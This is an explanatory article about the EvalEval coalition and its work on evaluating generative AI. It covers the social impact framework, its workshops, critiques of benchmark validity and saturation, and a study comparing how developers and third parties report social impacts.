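# EvalEval: the Evaluating Evaluations workshop and coalition

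## What EvalEval is and how it began

EvalEval, short for Evaluating Evaluations, is a research coalition that studies how people test generative AI systems, which produce text, images, audio and video. Its hosts are Hugging Face, which runs a large public repository of AI models and datasets; the University of Edinburgh; and EleutherAI, a research group that works on open language models and the software for testing them. The coalition grew out of a workshop of the same name at NeurIPS 2024, a leading machine-learning conference. The workshop built on a 2023 framework for assessing how generative AI affects people and society. The coalition says it does this work because evaluations are flawed, researchers have not agreed on how to document what an evaluation is good for, and some kinds of impact get much less attention than others.

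An AI evaluation is a systematic assessment of a model or system's behaviour, costs or effects. The most familiar kind is the benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare models. Most well-known benchmarks measure capability, such as skill at mathematics or programming. Social impact evaluations cover effects such as bias, privacy loss, environmental damage or labour conditions. Some evaluations require knowing where the model will be used, such as in a clinic or a bank, and those that don't are called base-level evaluations.

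First-party results come from the model's developer and third-party results from anyone else. Developers often publish theirs in a model card, a document released with a model that describes it and reports evaluation results. Both groups tend to use an evaluation harness, software that runs benchmarks on models and records the scores. Validity is how well a test measures what its makers say it measures. A benchmark is saturated when it no longer reliably separates the best models, typically because they all score close to the maximum. A schema is a fixed list of fields and formats for recording every evaluation result. Instance-level data are the model's output and score on each test item, rather than the average score that readers usually see.

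### The framework

When Solaiman, Talat and colleagues (2023) wrote *Evaluating the Social Impact of Generative AI Systems in Systems and Society*, there was no official standard for which social impacts to evaluate or how. They brought together thirty experts from industry, universities, civil society and government for two workshops. At the first, the experts discussed the possible impacts of systems in five modalities (text, image, video, audio and combinations of these). At the second, they grouped the impacts, collected existing methods for measuring them and considered how feasible each evaluation was. Participants worked under a modified form of the Chatham House Rule, which normally keeps speakers anonymous, and could choose to become authors of the paper.

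Thirty more researchers joined through a session at FAccT 2023, a conference on fairness, accountability and transparency in computing. Over the following year, a group of researchers reviewed the literature in each category and produced a longer second edition, which is now a chapter of the *Oxford Handbook on the Foundations and Regulation of Generative AI*.

Solaiman and colleagues define social impact broadly, as a system's effect on people and society over any span of time, and then narrow their attention to harmful effects that someone can measure. They leave out generative models inside robots, autonomous vehicles and military drones. What remains they divide into two levels. The lower level is the base system: a model, or a component such as its training data, with no application yet in view. For base systems they list seven categories:

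- bias, stereotypes and representational harms
- disparate performance
- cultural values and sensitive content
- privacy and data protection
- environmental costs
- financial costs
- data and content moderation labour

Evaluation methods are much more developed for some of these areas than for others. Bias has many tests, most of which check for harmful associations between social groups and particular words or sentiments. Disparate performance, which people often also call bias, is a separate problem in which the model works less well for some groups. Evaluators look for it by applying the same criteria across languages, accents or subpopulations and reporting each result separately. They mostly test privacy by trying to make a model reproduce its training data, which may contain phone numbers or medical records.

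Deciding what to count as a cost is difficult. Software can estimate the energy that a training run consumes, but researchers have not agreed on what belongs in a model's total carbon footprint. Financial cost usually means the price of computing, which leaves out much of the human labour. It also varies by language, because providers commonly charge by the token, a small chunk of text. Text in languages that were rare in the model's training data breaks into more tokens, so their speakers pay more for the same request. An evaluator would also want to know who labelled the data and screened out violent material, what instructions these workers had, how much they earned and whether they had psychological support. Companies that outsource the work document little of this, so there is little to evaluate.

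The upper level, people and society, has five categories. Trustworthiness and autonomy covers trust in the media, overreliance on AI outputs and personal privacy. Inequality, marginalization and violence includes the erasure of communities and abusive content. Concentration of authority covers surveillance, weapons and the imposition of one culture's norms on others. Labor and creativity covers jobs and intellectual property, and ecosystem and environment covers the planet and the widening gap between those who can and cannot afford to build AI. Each subcategory comes with suggestions for measuring and reducing the harm, but the measurements are often crude, such as counting the devices sold for surveillance systems.

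The main reason to separate the levels is that harm depends on context, and a base system has none yet. Whether a model's weak Swahili matters depends on who will use it and for what. But Solaiman and colleagues also think evaluators shouldn't wait for deployment, because tests of a base system can reveal patterns that would be unacceptable anywhere. The two levels also require different methods. Evaluators can do much of the base-level work with technical tests and documents. Research on society needs surveys and economic data, raises problems of consent, and has few ready-made evaluations for long-term effects.

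Every base-level category contributes to at least one of the societal ones. For example, a developer may add a content filter that removes slurs, and the filter may also remove the speech of a community that has reclaimed those words. An evaluator who repeats the disparate-performance tests after the filter is added may catch an early sign of this. Those tests don't measure the long-term effect on the community, which depends on where the system is used.

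Solaiman and colleagues write that evaluations without context give only narrow insight, and that many fit particular places and viewpoints too closely, as when someone tests a multilingual system only in English. A stereotype test can also wrongly flag a fact, such as a high rate of lactose intolerance in some population. They add that evaluations "cannot justify the rights-violating applications of generative AI", so a good score in all seven categories would not make an abusive use acceptable. They also ask evaluators to give every category equal importance, which would rule out reporting on bias in detail while skipping labour.

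The framework calls for policy bodies to standardise suitable evaluations for each category, but also argues that bias shifts too much between cultures and over time for anyone to standardise its evaluation fully. These positions are in some tension, but they are compatible if the standard fixes which questions evaluators must answer and how they report the answers, while letting the tests vary. EvalEval's later projects tend towards this approach, though the framework does not state it explicitly.

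### The workshop of December 2024

The workshop took place in Vancouver on 15 December 2024. For some years, NeurIPS had encouraged authors to consider the negative effects of their work in a Broader Impact statement. In *Evaluating Evaluations*, the official description of the event, Ghosh, Gohar and colleagues credited this with changing norms in the field but pointed out that authors still had no standard for assessing those effects.

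Ten of the twelve organisers had also co-written the framework. It lists them as Irene Solaiman, Yacine Jernite and Avijit Ghosh of Hugging Face; Zeerak Talat of the Mohamed Bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence; Usman Gohar of Iowa State University; Felix Friedrich of TU Darmstadt; Alberto Lusoli of Simon Fraser University; Jennifer Mickel of the University of Texas at Austin; Arjun Subramonian of the University of California, Los Angeles; and Michelle Lin of Mila, the Quebec AI institute. The other two organisers were Lucie-Aimée Kaffee and Cedric Whitney. Talat has since moved to Edinburgh and Mickel to EleutherAI, so each of the coalition's three hosts now employs at least one organiser.

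EvalEval's *Call for Tiny Papers* (2024) asked for papers of at most two pages, not counting references. Each could be either a short but complete piece of research or a "provocation" that challenged conventional wisdom about social impact evaluation. Reviewers and authors did not know each other's names. There were no formal proceedings, and authors could submit a short version of a paper that was also appearing at the main conference, which made it easier to take part. The suggested themes include all seven base-level categories, several in the framework's own wording. None of the five societal categories appears by name, although the call invited case studies of real applications.

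The organisers accepted 29 papers, nine for talks and twenty for posters (EvalEval, *Accepted Papers*, 2024). The papers cover much more than bias tests. One examines who benefits from "inclusion" in generative AI, another examines the use of nude images in machine-learning research, and others deal with Japanese-language benchmarks, audio models, copyright and labour-market surveys. In another paper, Hanna Wallach and nineteen co-authors treat the evaluation of generative AI as a social-science measurement problem.

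The day opened with an hour-long panel on the state of the field, including the incentives behind evaluations. The panellists were Abeba Birhane of Trinity College Dublin, Su Lin Blodgett of Microsoft Research, Abigail Jacobs of the University of Michigan, and Lee Wan Sie. Three sessions of talks followed, on ethics, on multimodal and cross-cultural methods, and on systematic approaches to impact assessment. Lunch and the posters came between the second and third sessions. In each of the first two sessions, three talks shared 25 minutes, and the audience then had 35 minutes to hold discussions in groups and report back.

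The afternoon ended with a session of nearly an hour that EvalEval listed as "Coalition Development". Participants discussed five possible lines of work: measurement modelling, criteria for judging evaluations, documentation standards, a repository of evaluation resources, and checklists with annual scorecards. The coalition's largest projects since then have been about documentation and a repository.

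The workshop's conclusions are harder to establish. In a draft of the event page, EvalEval's *Evaluating Evaluations* (2024), the organisers said they hoped to publish a comprehensive summary of the findings, an open repository and detailed policy recommendations within three months. The summary does not seem to have appeared. The accepted papers show what individual participants argued, and the final session shows what the organisers wanted to do next, but neither represents a common position.

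### The coalition

EleutherAI announced its partnership with Hugging Face and Edinburgh in a one-sentence notice, *EvalEval Coallition*. It describes an initiative to improve "the science and practice of language model evaluation" and does not mention social impact. The first projects, which EvalEval listed in 2025, were similarly broad: a study of benchmark saturation, a template for documenting evaluations of base systems, and tutorials for EleutherAI's own software, the LM Evaluation Harness. The coalition still describes its purpose as broader-impact evaluation, but much of its work also applies to capability benchmarks.

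EvalEval has three working groups: Research, Infrastructure and Organization. Researchers, practitioners and students can join by email or through the coalition's Slack workspace. EvalEval has listed twelve members by role. Four work at Hugging Face, two at EleutherAI, and one each at Edinburgh, ETH Zurich, Stanford, Berkeley and the companies Vijil and Alinia AI.

By 2026 the coalition had more than 500 people, according to EvalEval's own *A reporting layer for AI evaluations*. That presumably counts everyone who has joined the community, since its three biggest papers have between 35 and 48 authors each and many of the names recur. EvalEval's public profile lists its hosts and a contact address, but no funder. Hugging Face and EleutherAI both have a direct interest in the subject, since the coalition stores its data on Hugging Face and EleutherAI makes a widely used evaluation harness.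 Without published accounts, it is impossible to say how much of the coalition's work either pays for.

Leadership varies by project. Anka Reuel of Stanford, Avijit Ghosh of Hugging Face and Jenny Chim of Queen Mary University of London were the lead authors on the coalition's study of who reports AI's social impacts (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025, *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*). The study's six advisers included people from all three hosts. Reuel, Ghosh and Chim also led the work on a common format for presenting results, together with Wm. Matthew Kennedy of the Oxford Internet Institute. That format is described in *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026).

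A different team runs Every Eval Ever, a shared database of evaluation results. Jan Batzner of the Technical University of Munich co-leads it, Leshem Choshen of IBM is one of its senior leaders and Ghosh oversees it, according to IBM Research's *Bringing a common language to AI evaluation*. The same article traces the project to the 2024 workshop and credits Choshen with leading that event, but the conference's own page does not list Choshen among the twelve organisers. Significant contributions to the database can earn co-authorship, according to *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026).

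The coalition has kept meeting alongside large conferences. On 8 December 2025, around the time of NeurIPS, it held a full-day event in San Diego with the University of California, San Diego, and the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a British government body that tests advanced AI models. EvalEval's *Evaluating AI in Practice* (2025) lists the themes as statistical methods, social context and the interpretation of results. Stella Biderman of EleutherAI was scheduled to give the keynote, and the event page lists 121 attendees. UK AISI was the first government body to co-host, and it brought different priorities. Its *UKAISI at NeurIPS 2025* (2025) links the event to the question of whether capability tests track the real-world risks that worry the institute.

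The 2026 meeting also took place in San Diego, on the afternoon of 4 July, as a workshop at ACL, the main conference on computational linguistics. The Munich Center for Machine Learning (MCML) announcement, *ACL 2026 Workshop on Evaluating Evaluations* (2026), lists a panel on how model developers use evaluations in practice, talks and posters, community awards, and a shared task in which participants help build a standard database of results. Social impact, the focus of the 2024 workshop's title, was one of several topics in the ACL programme, along with measurement theory, infrastructure and cost.

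The main outputs so far, starting with the framework that came before the coalition, are:

- 2023: *Evaluating the Social Impact of Generative AI Systems in Systems and Society*, later a chapter of the Oxford handbook
- November 2025: *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*
- February 2026: launch of Every Eval Ever
- June 2026: *Every Eval Ever*, the paper on the database
- June 2026: *Evaluation Cards*

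## What its participants think is wrong with AI evaluation

The researchers around EvalEval think current AI evaluation is poor, but they disagree about why. Some think evaluators build tests before deciding what to measure. Others doubt that anyone can assess a system's social impact without knowing where it will be used, or object that the people harmed had no part in defining the harms. The coalition's study of benchmarks found that many popular tests can no longer statistically distinguish the best models from one another.

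### From a vague idea to a score

Suppose a company wants to know how often its chatbot demeans social groups. There is no meter for this, as there is for electricity, and people disagree about what counts as demeaning. Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, an expanded version of their workshop paper, point out that social scientists have spent over fifty years measuring contested ideas such as democracy and media bias. They want AI evaluators to adopt the same method, which has four levels:

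1. The *background concept* is everything that people might mean by demeaning text, about any group.
2. The *systematized concept* is an explicit definition that specifies what to look for. The evaluators might choose three groups (women, people over 40 and people with disabilities) and list the ways in which text demeans them, such as by comparing them to animals, objects or a disease. The amount of demeaning text in an answer is then the number of times these patterns occur.
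3. The *measurement instruments* are the means of counting, which include the human annotators' guidelines and the rule for adding up their counts.
4. The *measurements* are the numbers that evaluators get by applying the instruments to a sample of the chatbot's answers.

Wallach and colleagues' main complaint is that AI researchers often jump from the first level to the third. Their examples include StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, two widely used tests of stereotyping in language models. Both define a stereotype in general terms and rely on crowdworkers to work out the details. One worker may count a true generalisation about a group as a stereotype while another does not, which makes it hard to say what the test's score measures.

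Skipping the second level also makes disagreements harder to settle. If two stereotype tests rank the same models differently, the cause could be different ideas of what a stereotype is or a mistake in the counting. Skipping this level also excludes people outside machine learning. Few of them can criticise a classifier, but a disabled person can read a list of demeaning patterns and notice that it omits calling disabled people "inspirational".

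With abstract concepts there is no agreed set of right answers to check a test against, so Wallach and colleagues recommend seven kinds of evidence for validity:

- **Face validity:** the definition and the test look reasonable.
- **Content validity:** they cover the important parts of the concept.
- **Convergent validity:** the results resemble those of other tests, already validated, of the same or a similar concept.
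- **Discriminant validity:** the results don't merely track something else, such as hostile or negative text in general.
- **Hypothesis validity:** the results fit what people already know, for instance that demeaning text is a common source of complaints.
- **Predictive validity:** the results predict related facts, such as whether the user's prompt mentioned one of the groups.
- **Consequential validity:** the effects of measuring are acceptable. A company that used the scores to suppress demeaning text might also block answers to disabled users who want help writing about their own lives.

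Capability tests have the same weakness. Wallach and colleagues note that "mathematical reasoning" means different things in different benchmarks, and that some scores correlate with how often particular numbers appear in a model's training data, which should have nothing to do with reasoning. Privacy tests also depend on choices that readers rarely see. To test whether a model repeats its training data, an evaluator has to decide whether a 30-token match counts or only a 50-token one, and whether a translation counts.

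They also answer the practical objection that current evaluations "kind of work" by arguing that this is no longer good enough when companies deploy the systems so widely. They agree that changing the field's habits would take a lot of work. They do not compare a benchmark built their way with one built the usual way, and they offer no fixed standard for when a test is valid enough. Their case that existing scores are hard to interpret is therefore stronger than their case that their method would lead to better decisions, though they do not promise that it would.

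### Context and power

In *Troubling Taxonomies in GenAI Evaluation*, Berman, Cooper and colleagues (2024) criticise the lists of harms that guide much social impact work, including the framework by Solaiman and colleagues. These lists are usually organised by technology, with one for language models and another for image generators. Berman and colleagues ask readers to imagine lists organised by social setting instead. They think organising by technology makes technology look like the main cause of harm and developers look like the people who should deal with it.

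They make three claims about societal impacts. The first is that an impact depends on the application and the setting, and is uncertain even when both are known. This makes predictions hard to check and any list of impacts incomplete.

They also argue that some impacts have no common scale. Their example is a language model that works poorly in an Indigenous language. An evaluator who measures disparate performance will see a gap, and one way to close it is to collect more text and speech. But some Australian Aboriginal and Māori communities give priority to controlling their cultural knowledge, including language data, so that they can pass it on to later generations. Collecting more data to improve the model may therefore harm them. No formula for weighing accuracy against control over data can settle whether to collect it, and Berman and colleagues say the decision needs community leadership.

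Their third claim is that whoever writes the list has the power to decide which harms count, and that a standard list gives those decisions more force. They compare this with cost-benefit analysis in environmental policy, which expresses the value of nature in money.

Berman and colleagues conclude that effort should move from predicting harms to governing systems in use, with the affected communities taking part in decisions. They still see lists of harms as useful for this. But they leave practical recommendations for another paper, and they don't discuss the fact that monitoring often finds a harm only after someone has suffered it. A regulator would also need some evidence before deciding whether to allow a system. The language example is still strong, because the test could be perfectly accurate and still lead a developer to take the wrong action.

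### Whose knowledge counts

Zoe Kahn and Nitin Kohli of the University of California, Berkeley, accept the idea of categories but question who draws them up. In *Provocation on Expertise in Social Impact Evaluations of Generative AI (and Beyond)* (2024), they distinguish domain experts, who have professional training, from experiential experts, who live with the matter in question or are close to someone who does. They credit the framework with drawing on a wide range of domain experts but say it included no experiential experts.

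Their evidence comes from a cash transfer programme that Togo's government ran during the Covid-19 pandemic, using machine learning and mobile phone records to decide who was eligible. Privacy and development specialists worried about surveillance, consent and whether someone could re-identify people in the data. Villagers were more concerned that a spouse, relatives or neighbours might see their data. A privacy test that checks only whether a model reveals its training data wouldn't measure how much damage a disclosure does within a household.

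Kahn first asked villagers to imagine good and bad uses of phone data, and many responded with blank stares. The researchers then used pictures and stories to explain what the records contain, and villagers had plenty to say when asked how they would feel if particular people saw the records. Kahn and Kohli do not claim that the villagers were right and the specialists wrong, and they leave open who should decide when the two disagree. The study shows that specialists can miss a kind of harm, but because it was about phone records rather than generative AI, it does not show which harms the framework has missed.

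Inviting more people to take part can also create problems. Dalal, Hall and Johnson (2024), in *Provocation*, imagine Thuy, a cultural preservation activist in Vietnam who labels photographs to help a company's image generator depict Vietnamese culture accurately. The company pays Thuy once and keeps the data and the model. It may then charge for access to the improved product, so Thuy's community has to pay for something it helped build.

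The indirect benefits are also uncertain. Accurate images in advertisements may make Vietnamese people more visible without improving their material circumstances. Textbook publishers may stop paying Vietnamese consultants once a machine can produce the pictures. Better likenesses are also useful for impersonation. Dalal and colleagues invented the case from their experience of community research, so it identifies risks without showing how common they are. They support participation and want companies to be more open about who is likely to benefit. Their argument implies that the people Kahn and Kohli would ask to define a harm also need a say in what happens next.

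### Can anyone assess social impact before deployment?

According to the framework, evaluators can assess part of it, at the base level. Berman and colleagues think that impacts arise only when someone uses a system in a particular place. Wallach and colleagues are less opposed to early testing, but they say that a test that is valid in one context may not be valid in another. Their method also requires a sample of outputs from a defined population, and that population is hard to choose for a model that has no users yet. An evaluator may not know, for example, whether to collect answers to schoolchildren's questions or to recruiters' requests.

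The coalition replied in its 2025 study of who reports social impacts, which keeps the seven base-level categories and leaves out the societal ones. Reuel and colleagues argue that developers control the base-level matters and that evaluators can often assess them without knowing the application. They acknowledge that researchers have no widely accepted list of social impacts, and say the alternatives were too detailed to apply, too general, or limited to model behaviour.

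They concede that bias is "deployment- and context-dependent" and hard to describe fully for a model that has no application. They include it anyway because a model's associations and skews give useful early warnings. Solaiman and colleagues made a similar point in the original framework, writing that there is "no universal evaluation" and that people should use any metric with the deployment in mind.

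The reply is convincing for some categories and weaker for others. The energy used to train a model and the wages of the people who labelled its data are the same whether the customer is a hospital or a games company. Privacy is a mixed case, since an evaluator can test whether a model repeats personal data but cannot tell from this who would be hurt. For bias and offensive content, the setting can change whether an output is harmful. A base-level result in these areas is therefore a reason to investigate further, and a good result does not show that a product is safe for the people it affects.

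The reply does not address the objection about power. Reuel and colleagues chose categories they could apply to many models, which is sensible for a survey, but it means specialists still decide what to count.

### How many benchmarks have stopped working?

The coalition has also tested whether benchmarks still separate the best models, which is a narrower question than validity. In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) found 190 benchmarks in 61 developer reports from January 2022 to November 2025. They kept text-only benchmarks that had good documentation and usable leaderboards and that generally appeared in at least five reports. After they added some to fill gaps, they had 60 benchmarks, most of which test capability.

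Akhtar and colleagues call a benchmark saturated if its top models are statistically indistinguishable and their scores are close to the highest that anyone can achieve. If only the first condition holds, they call it stagnated. Their index is

S = exp(−R²), where R = (s₁ − s₅) / SE.

Here s₁ and s₅ are the scores of the first and fifth models, as fractions of 1, and SE is the standard error of the gap between them, which is an estimate of how much the gap would vary by chance:

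SE = √[(s₁(1 − s₁) + s₅(1 − s₅)) / n^0.5]

Here n is the number of test items. When the gap is small compared with the noise, R is close to 0 and S is close to 1. Akhtar and colleagues call saturation high when the index is at least 0.7 and very high when it is at least 0.9. By this measure, 29 of the 60 benchmarks are saturated, 14 of them very highly.

The usual formula for a standard error divides by n, here the number of questions. Akhtar and colleagues use the square root of n so that test size does not dominate the result, which treats a test of 1,000 questions as if it had about 32. If the best model scores 0.90 on such a test and the fifth scores 0.87, the standard error is about 0.080, R is 0.37 and S is 0.87, which is high saturation. With the same scores and the usual formula, the standard error is about 0.014, R is 2.1 and S is 0.01, which is low saturation.

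The study's published examples are just as sensitive. The last column of the table below shows the result of repeating the calculation for each example with the full number of items.

| Benchmark | Items | Gap between first and fifth (points) | Published index | Index with full test size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 500 | 1.0 | 0.92 (very high) | 0.14 (low) |
| LiveBench | 1,000 | 1.09 | 0.99 (very high) | 0.70 (high) |
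| LiveCodeBench | 1,000 | 3.9 | 0.77 (high) | below 0.01 (very low) |
| TruthfulQA | 817 | 6.7 | 0.55 (moderate) | below 0.01 (very low) |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 2,500 | 11.4 | 0.22 (low) | below 0.01 (very low) |

All five move to a lower class, and two of the three that counted as saturated no longer do. But the full test size isn't obviously the better choice, because it would give MATH-500 a low saturation rating even though the top five models all score above 98% on it. The ranking of benchmarks is more informative than the headline count of 29, which depends heavily on one setting.

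The saturation ratings also depend on where the study sets its cut-off. Its significance test cannot distinguish the top models when R is below 1.96, but the study rates a benchmark as highly saturated only when R is about 0.6 or less. Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions, has an R of 1.23, so the test cannot distinguish its top five models, although Akhtar and colleagues say that the benchmark retains strong power to separate models. Item-by-item results would allow a better estimate of the noise, because the models answer the same questions and tend to get the same ones wrong.

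Another problem is that the index measures how closely the top scores cluster, not how near they are to a ceiling. The study uses the best score so far as a stand-in for the highest possible score, so the leading model is always at the "ceiling". LiveBench gets an index of 0.99 with top scores of around 79%, which Akhtar and colleagues themselves describe as stagnation. The 29 benchmarks therefore include some on which models can still improve a lot. Akhtar and Reuel's slides on the study, *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (2026), give the first version of ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles, as a case where stagnation ended after a breakthrough in model design.

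The study's claims about causes also need care. The slides list the idea that private test sets prevent saturation as a myth, but one analysis in the paper includes only four private benchmarks and another only eight, too few to rule out a useful effect. The finding that larger tests saturate less comes partly from the formula, because adding items lowers the index even if every score stays the same. Using more questions is still good advice because it reduces noise.

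Age is a more promising explanation for saturation. About 43% of benchmarks released in the previous two years were saturated, against 55% of those more than five years old. That trend is not statistically significant on its own, but in a regression that also includes test size, question format and other properties, age and test size are the most consistent predictors. The two results are compatible because differences in test size and design can hide an effect of age in the simple comparison. However, the regression fits many variables to only 60 benchmarks, so its close fit (an R² of 0.88) may not hold for new ones. It also can't show why older benchmarks saturate. Developers may have tuned their models to them, or the questions may have leaked into training data.

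The scores also date from about late 2025, when the leading models in the published examples included GPT-5 and Grok 4. Akhtar and colleagues named ARC-AGI and BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, as tests that had held up well, but newer models may have changed that, since scores can rise quickly. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the best listed score rose from 38.8% in the benchmark's original 2023 paper to 87.7% in Akhtar and colleagues' snapshot.

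If a test is valid, saturation with the best models all scoring near its true maximum probably means they have mastered the task. Akhtar and Reuel think the worst case is a saturated benchmark with known validity problems, because it can make people falsely confident that they have settled a question about capability. Forty of the 60 benchmarks had documented quality problems, such as wrong answers, ambiguous questions or test items that had leaked into training data.

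## Who reports the social impacts of AI models

Developers routinely publish capability scores. Reuel and colleagues studied how often developers also publish social impact evaluations, and how much outsiders add. The 2026 version of the study, which appeared at the machine-learning conference ICML, covers release reports for 186 models from 54 developers. A release report here means everything a developer published at launch, such as a technical report, a model card and blog posts. The study also covers 248 sources published after release, mostly papers and leaderboards by third parties.

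Sixteen volunteers with backgrounds in AI research scored this material from 0 to 3 on how much detail it gave in each of the framework's seven base-level categories. The examples below illustrate the scoring guide.

| Score | Bias | Environmental cost |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing, or a general remark that AI can be biased | Nothing |
| 1 | "We check our model for bias" | The type of chip and the training time, from which a reader could estimate energy use |
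| 2 | A score on a named benchmark, with little about how the developer ran it | A figure for emissions, but not how the developer worked it out |
| 3 | The test data, metric and procedure, with the limits of the result | A figure for emissions, with its derivation and context |

A second volunteer independently repeated 390 of the judgements to check the scoring. The two scores matched exactly in 85% and were within one point in 96%, so the scale is fairly reliable. But it doesn't measure how good an evaluation is, as Reuel and colleagues acknowledge. A developer who carefully documents a badly designed stereotype test can still get a 3.

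### How far developers lag behind outsiders

First-party results averaged 0.77 and third-party results 2.64. Only part of this difference comes from how the study scored categories that a source left out. Every release report received a score in all seven categories, with a 0 for each one it omitted, while outside sources received scores only for the categories they set out to study. A model card that didn't mention energy use therefore got a 0 in the environmental category, but an outside paper about stereotypes that didn't mention it got no score there.

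About two thirds of the scores for release reports are zeros. The table below shows separately how often developers reported nothing and how much detail they gave when they did report. It is calculated from the averages and counts in the study's appendices. The last column covers everything published after release, about 93% of which came from third parties.

| Category | Release reports with nothing | Average, all release reports | Average, only those that cover it | Average, later sources |
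|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bias and stereotypes | 67% | 0.70 | 2.1 | 2.8 |
| Sensitive content | 50% | 0.92 | 1.8 | 2.6 |
| Disparate performance | 65% | 0.72 | 2.1 | 2.9 |
| Environmental costs | 59% | 0.66 | 1.6 | 2.5 |
| Privacy | 83% | 0.28 | 1.6 | 2.4 |
| Financial costs | 54% | 0.54 | 1.2 | 1.0 |
| Data and moderation labour | 92% | 0.12 | 1.5 | no sources |

Release reports average 0.56 across all categories, or about 1.7 across only the categories they cover. The published figure of 0.77 also includes studies that developers released later, which average about 2. Excluding categories where nothing was reported narrows the gap with third parties from 1.9 points to about 0.9. Developers still give less detail in most categories, but the larger problem is that they usually report nothing about a given category. On financial costs, the developers who report anything score slightly higher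 than third parties.

It is reasonable to count omissions, because a buyer who wants to know about privacy learns nothing from a model card that leaves it out. Reuel and colleagues make this a principle of their later project, Evaluation Cards: "Silence about a safety benchmark is itself information." But counting omissions also means that the two averages measure different things. The first-party average mostly measures how much of a seven-item list developers cover, while the third-party average measures how well researchers document the subjects they choose.

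Reuel and colleagues also ran a regression that controls for the developer, its country, the type of organisation, the model's openness and the year. In this regression, the odds of a higher score for first-party reports are between a ninth and a hundredth of the odds for third-party ones. It includes the same zeros, though, so it doesn't remove the problem. They write that the gap persists in all seven categories, but their results support this for only six. For labour, the estimate is close to zero and very uncertain because the sample contains no third-party evaluations to compare with.

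Google's release reports were the most detailed, with an average score of 1.30 across 15 models, followed by Meta's at 1.18. Cohere averaged 1.00, OpenAI 0.74, Anthropic 0.51 and Mistral 0.32. At least ten developers, including xAI and Tencent, scored 0 in every category. Because these averages cover several years of releases, they can overstate how much detail a company now reports. Meta reported on bias in detail for its OPT, Llama 1 and Llama 2 models, but mentioned it only vaguely for its most recent release in the study.

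Some information reaches the public late. OpenAI released GPT-3.5 without an accompanying report and published fairness results about a year and a half later. Environmental figures for Gemini 2.0 and Mistral Large came out six to eighteen months after release, by which time many customers had presumably already chosen a model.

### Is reporting getting worse?

Reuel and colleagues say that reporting has declined, especially on environmental costs and bias. The average score for environmental detail fell from 2.25 in the third quarter of 2022 to 0.18 in the third quarter of 2025. The first figure comes from only four models and the second from eleven, so one unusually thorough report could change either a lot.

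Combining the quarters gives a steadier picture. Weighted by the number of models, the yearly averages are:

| Year | Models | Environmental costs | Bias | All seven categories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 17 | 1.71 | 0.94 | 0.84 |
| 2023 | 38 | 0.58 | 0.87 | 0.58 |
| 2024 | 74 | 0.65 | 0.58 | 0.55 |
| 2025 (to September) | 47 | 0.23 | 0.57 | 0.42 |

Reporting on environmental impacts fell in two steps, one after 2022 and another in 2025. Some of the first drop may reflect a change in who was releasing models, since academic and non-profit developers tend to report more on the environment than companies do. But in the study, reporting also fell between successive models from the same developer, so that change doesn't explain the whole decline.

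The evidence of a decline is weaker for bias. The average score fell between 2023 and 2024 and then levelled off. In the third quarter of 2025 it was 1.09, higher than the 2022 average. The overall score also rebounded that quarter, from 0.28 to 0.66, its highest level since early 2024. Scores for bias, sensitive content and privacy all rose, while the score for environmental detail kept falling. One quarter with eleven models can't establish a recovery, but it weakens the claim of a general decline.

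### Why developers leave things out

Reuel and colleagues interviewed ten people in autumn 2025 to help explain these patterns. They describe the interviewees as representatives of model developers, but the appendix lists five people at companies, two at non-profits, two academics and one person from a civil society group.

The interviewees gave several reasons. A model designer at a company said that evaluations often run only if they help product adoption or affect business metrics, or "if regulation forces us". The designer also said the company gave bias some attention but played it down in the current political climate. Someone at another company called the environment a touchy subject and said that firms report nothing because they don't want to look bad. Concern for reputation can also motivate companies to address a problem. One of the academics said companies focus on toxic output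 because it already counts as a corporate risk, whereas bias and unequal performance are less tied to their reputation.

Other obstacles are practical. Interviewees mentioned a lack of meaningful tests for most categories, the time it takes to design new ones and a shortage of research staff. Even developers willing to report emissions may struggle to calculate them from energy use, because the result depends on the data centre's location, which some computing providers won't disclose.

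These accounts are plausible, but they can't show how common each reason is. The authors found interviewees through their professional contacts, and all ten were in North America or Europe. Under the interview guide, interviewers were also to show charts of reporting trends before asking what caused them, which invited people to explain a decline rather than question it. The comments about politics and regulation are strong claims from one person.

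The interviews are more useful for showing which gaps outsiders can fill. Anyone with access to a model can test it for stereotypes or compare its performance across languages. Only the developer can say with authority where the training data came from, how much computing power the training used, what it cost, and how many people labelled the data, in which countries and for which tasks. Of 186 release reports, just 15 (8.06%) mention data and moderation labour. Outsiders can sometimes estimate environmental costs, but the study found no third-party environmental evaluation of Anthropic's models, all of which are closed.

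Third parties mostly study popular models from the United States and, to a lesser extent, China. Other models may therefore get little scrutiny from anyone, although the study chose prominent models, which partly explains this pattern.

### The coalition's conflicts of interest

Reuel and colleagues disclose that coalition members worked on some of the models or evaluations in the sample. Two of the coalition's three hosts, Hugging Face and EleutherAI, are also among the developers. The average score for all release reports was 0.56, compared with 0.43 for Hugging Face's five models and 0.61 for EleutherAI's four. Both scored 0 for labour, and EleutherAI also scored 0 for sensitive content. BigScience, a research project that Hugging Face coordinated, scored 0.86.

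There is no sign in these scores that the coalition favoured its hosts. The study used the same scoring guide for every model, lead authors settled disagreements in the double-checked sample, and the scores are public, so anyone can redo them. One of the study's advisers, Sanmi Koyejo of Stanford, receives some funding from OpenAI, Microsoft and Google. All three scored above average, but nothing in the study indicates that the funding affected the scoring.

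The study's conclusions also raise a less obvious conflict of interest. Many of its authors evaluate other people's models, and the coalition builds shared tools for evaluation results. The study finds that third parties do the better work, and it recommends stronger support for them and shared tools for combining their results. The recommendations may still be right, but the conflict is a good reason to explain how the study treats silence when quoting the 0.77 and 2.64.

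### Should the law require disclosure?

In their preprint, Reuel and colleagues asked for policies that "promote" developer transparency, which they changed to "mandate" in the ICML abstract. The case for requiring disclosure by law is strongest for facts that only developers have, such as electricity use or data workers' pay. Developers used to report more about their environmental impact, which shows that such reporting is possible.

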